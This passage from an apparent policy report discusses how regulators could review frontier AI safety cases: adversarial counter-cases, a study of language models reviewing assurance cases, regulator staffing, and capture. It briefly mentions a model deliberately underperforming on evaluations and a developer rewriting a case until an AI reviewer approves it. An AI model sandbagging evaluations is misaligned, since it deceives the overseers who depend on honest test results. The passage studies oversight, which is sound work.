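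An accrediting authority would also need to know which reviewers are competent. It could give each candidate a mock safety case with hidden faults, such as an impossible task or an unsupported claim, and count how many the candidate finds. Years of experience and qualifications are much weaker evidence of this skill.

### A rival case against the developer

Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues, citing Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry, object that British defence authorities rejected risk cases. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Haddon-Cave proposed something different. He wanted the organisation responsible for an aircraft to keep writing the document but call it a risk case, so that its writers would think about danger instead of assuming safety. The ministry's rejection of that idea has little bearing on a second document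 written by an independent critic. Feakins and colleagues also don't report the ministry's reasons, so readers can't tell from their paper whether those reasons would apply to AI.

The three counter-cases against DeepMind are better evidence about adversarial review. They exposed the false premise about human oversight, but they also required proof that the model had not underperformed on purpose, which is impossible to provide. A regulator therefore has to be as sceptical of a critic's case as of the developer's.

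A critic without access to Model X could easily show that the tests ignore stolen passwords, but could hardly show that the model would attack a hospital. Because the developer has the burden of proof, a counter-case that defeats a necessary claim should be enough for the regulator to send the application back. The regulator could commission a counter-case for every application in its strictest class and pay the critic the same fee whatever the outcome.

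### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so regulators may want AI to help read them. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested this with four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The models reviewed four existing assurance cases written by people, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving system. Each model applied the four steps of the standard review process separately, under three kinds of instruction, and repeated each review five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

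The models rated each assurance case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed on how to rate individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was negative in nine of twelve comparisons and never higher than 0.15.

A human assessor then rated the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again with 1 as the best score. The models' instructions made a large difference. The worst average was 3.59, from GPT-4o with a bare description of the task, and the best was 1.95, from DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

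The reviews were most useful for finding structural errors, where DeepSeek-R1's best score was 1.55 (lower is better). On attempts to defeat the argument, the step that matters most for safety, no model scored better than 2.7 for usefulness. All the models sometimes missed unsupported claims or invented problems. In the infusion pump case, two claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence although only one did. Models also criticised references to outside documents that they hadn't been given.

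Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so these scores don't measure how many faults the models would miss when reviewing cases for a regulator. One person rated all 960 reviews, after working out guidelines with a colleague on a sample. The models may also have seen some of the cases in training. All four are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to what current models can do.

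A regulator could test AI models on the mock safety cases that it uses to accredit people, counting how many planted faults each model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Even a model that did well should not decide whether a safety case is valid, because a developer could ask its own AI to rewrite the case until a similar AI approved it, and the two might share blind spots. Models are better suited to checking completeness, since an official can quickly confirm a finding such as a missing definition of "serious", but they can't tell from the text whether a developer's logs are genuine.

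### Capacity, independence and capture

The AI Office may not have enough people for detailed reviews. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If ten developers each released five models a year and a full review took 12 person-months, the reviews alone would need 50 full-time staff, and the office would also need people to investigate incidents and write guidance.

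A regulator can reduce this load by concentrating on the most dangerous models. The EU Code also lets a developer do less for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, if the developer justifies the comparison. This saves work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the later models. Notified bodies could also be scarce, and Locherer and colleagues mention a potential shortage for AI in machinery. If there aren't enough reviewers, a regulator will be tempted to approve applications because they are well presented.

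Outside experts can help if they are independent. When the Commission appoints one, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers, including the developer's competitors, in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility may be necessary, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked with a developer. Formal independence also doesn't guarantee a careful review, since the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work it had not read.

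Capture is harder to detect than a conflict of interest. From August 2025, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, a year before it could enforce their duties. Such talks can improve a weak safety case before release, and the nuclear regulator also comments on early drafts. But officials who have spent months helping a company improve its case may find it hard to refuse the final version. The regulator could give the decision to staff who took no part in the talks, and publish its reasons with only the dangerous details removed. Outsiders could then compare decisions and notice if the regulator kept licensing one company on evidence it had rejected from another.
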